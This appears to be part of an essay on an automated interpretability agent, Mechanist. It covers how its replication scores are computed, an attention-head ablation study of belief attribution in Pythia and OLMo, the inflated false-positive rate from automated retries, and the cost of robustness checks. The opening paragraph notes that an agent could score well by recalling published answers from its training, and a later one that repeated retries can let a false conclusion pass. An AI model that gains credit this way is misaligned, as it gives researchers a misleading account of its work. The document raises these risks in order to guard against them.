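These scores measure how well the system did the work. An agent could score highly by showing that a claim was false, so an average of 87% doesn't mean that 87% of the claims held up. Agents also got credit for agreeing with the original paper or plausibly explaining any difference, which could favour an agent that remembered the published answer from its training. Bai and colleagues warn about this risk in replications, and it is a good reason to include some false claims in future tests.

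Mechanist can also investigate new questions, and it runs several of the checks that statisticians ask for when it does. In one investigation, it told a model that someone called James believed something false, such as that the 2026 World Cup final was in Los Angeles, and asked for the truth or for James's belief. In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head reduced accuracy on questions about James's beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34. Accuracy on questions about the truth fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when three other heads were switched off. Switching off random heads had little effect. The system found similar heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, and used checkpoints to follow how the heads developed during training.

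Wang, Fang and colleagues conclude that models have separate heads for their own beliefs and for other people's. The finding is stable in several respects, but this interpretation may still be wrong. When the system switched off the three heads, accuracy on James's beliefs rose to 1.00, apparently because the model had begun to repeat the city in the prompt whatever the question was. The three heads may therefore give memorized facts more weight than statements in the prompt, without representing whose belief is whose. Testing a prompt that names the wrong city without attributing it to anyone would help to distinguish the two explanations, whereas repeating the same experiment would not.

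Automated retries also make it more likely that a false conclusion will pass by luck. When a conclusion fails its checks, Mechanist revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the result is reliable enough or its budget runs out. If each attempt at a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes is about 40%. An agent should therefore report every attempt and run its final check on data it hasn't used before.

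### Whether stability checks still cost too much

People who object that stability checks demand too much may be thinking of computation, labour or retraining. Computation was never a strong objection to checking an existing finding, because a few thousand extra runs use very little compared with training. Agents now also weaken the objection about labour. A laboratory that uses them for its own research could have one agent reword the prompts, another try random directions and a third work from the claim alone. It would still need people to judge whether the checks suited the claim, particularly for safety studies, where Mechanist did worst.

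Agents don't make a second training run of a frontier model affordable or give outsiders access to closed weights. Cost therefore remains a strong objection to testing claims about what training generally produces. When a claim is about a finished model, a developer can reasonably say that the result is preliminary or that releasing the details would create a risk, but it is now harder to argue that rewording the prompts or trying 20 random directions would cost too much.
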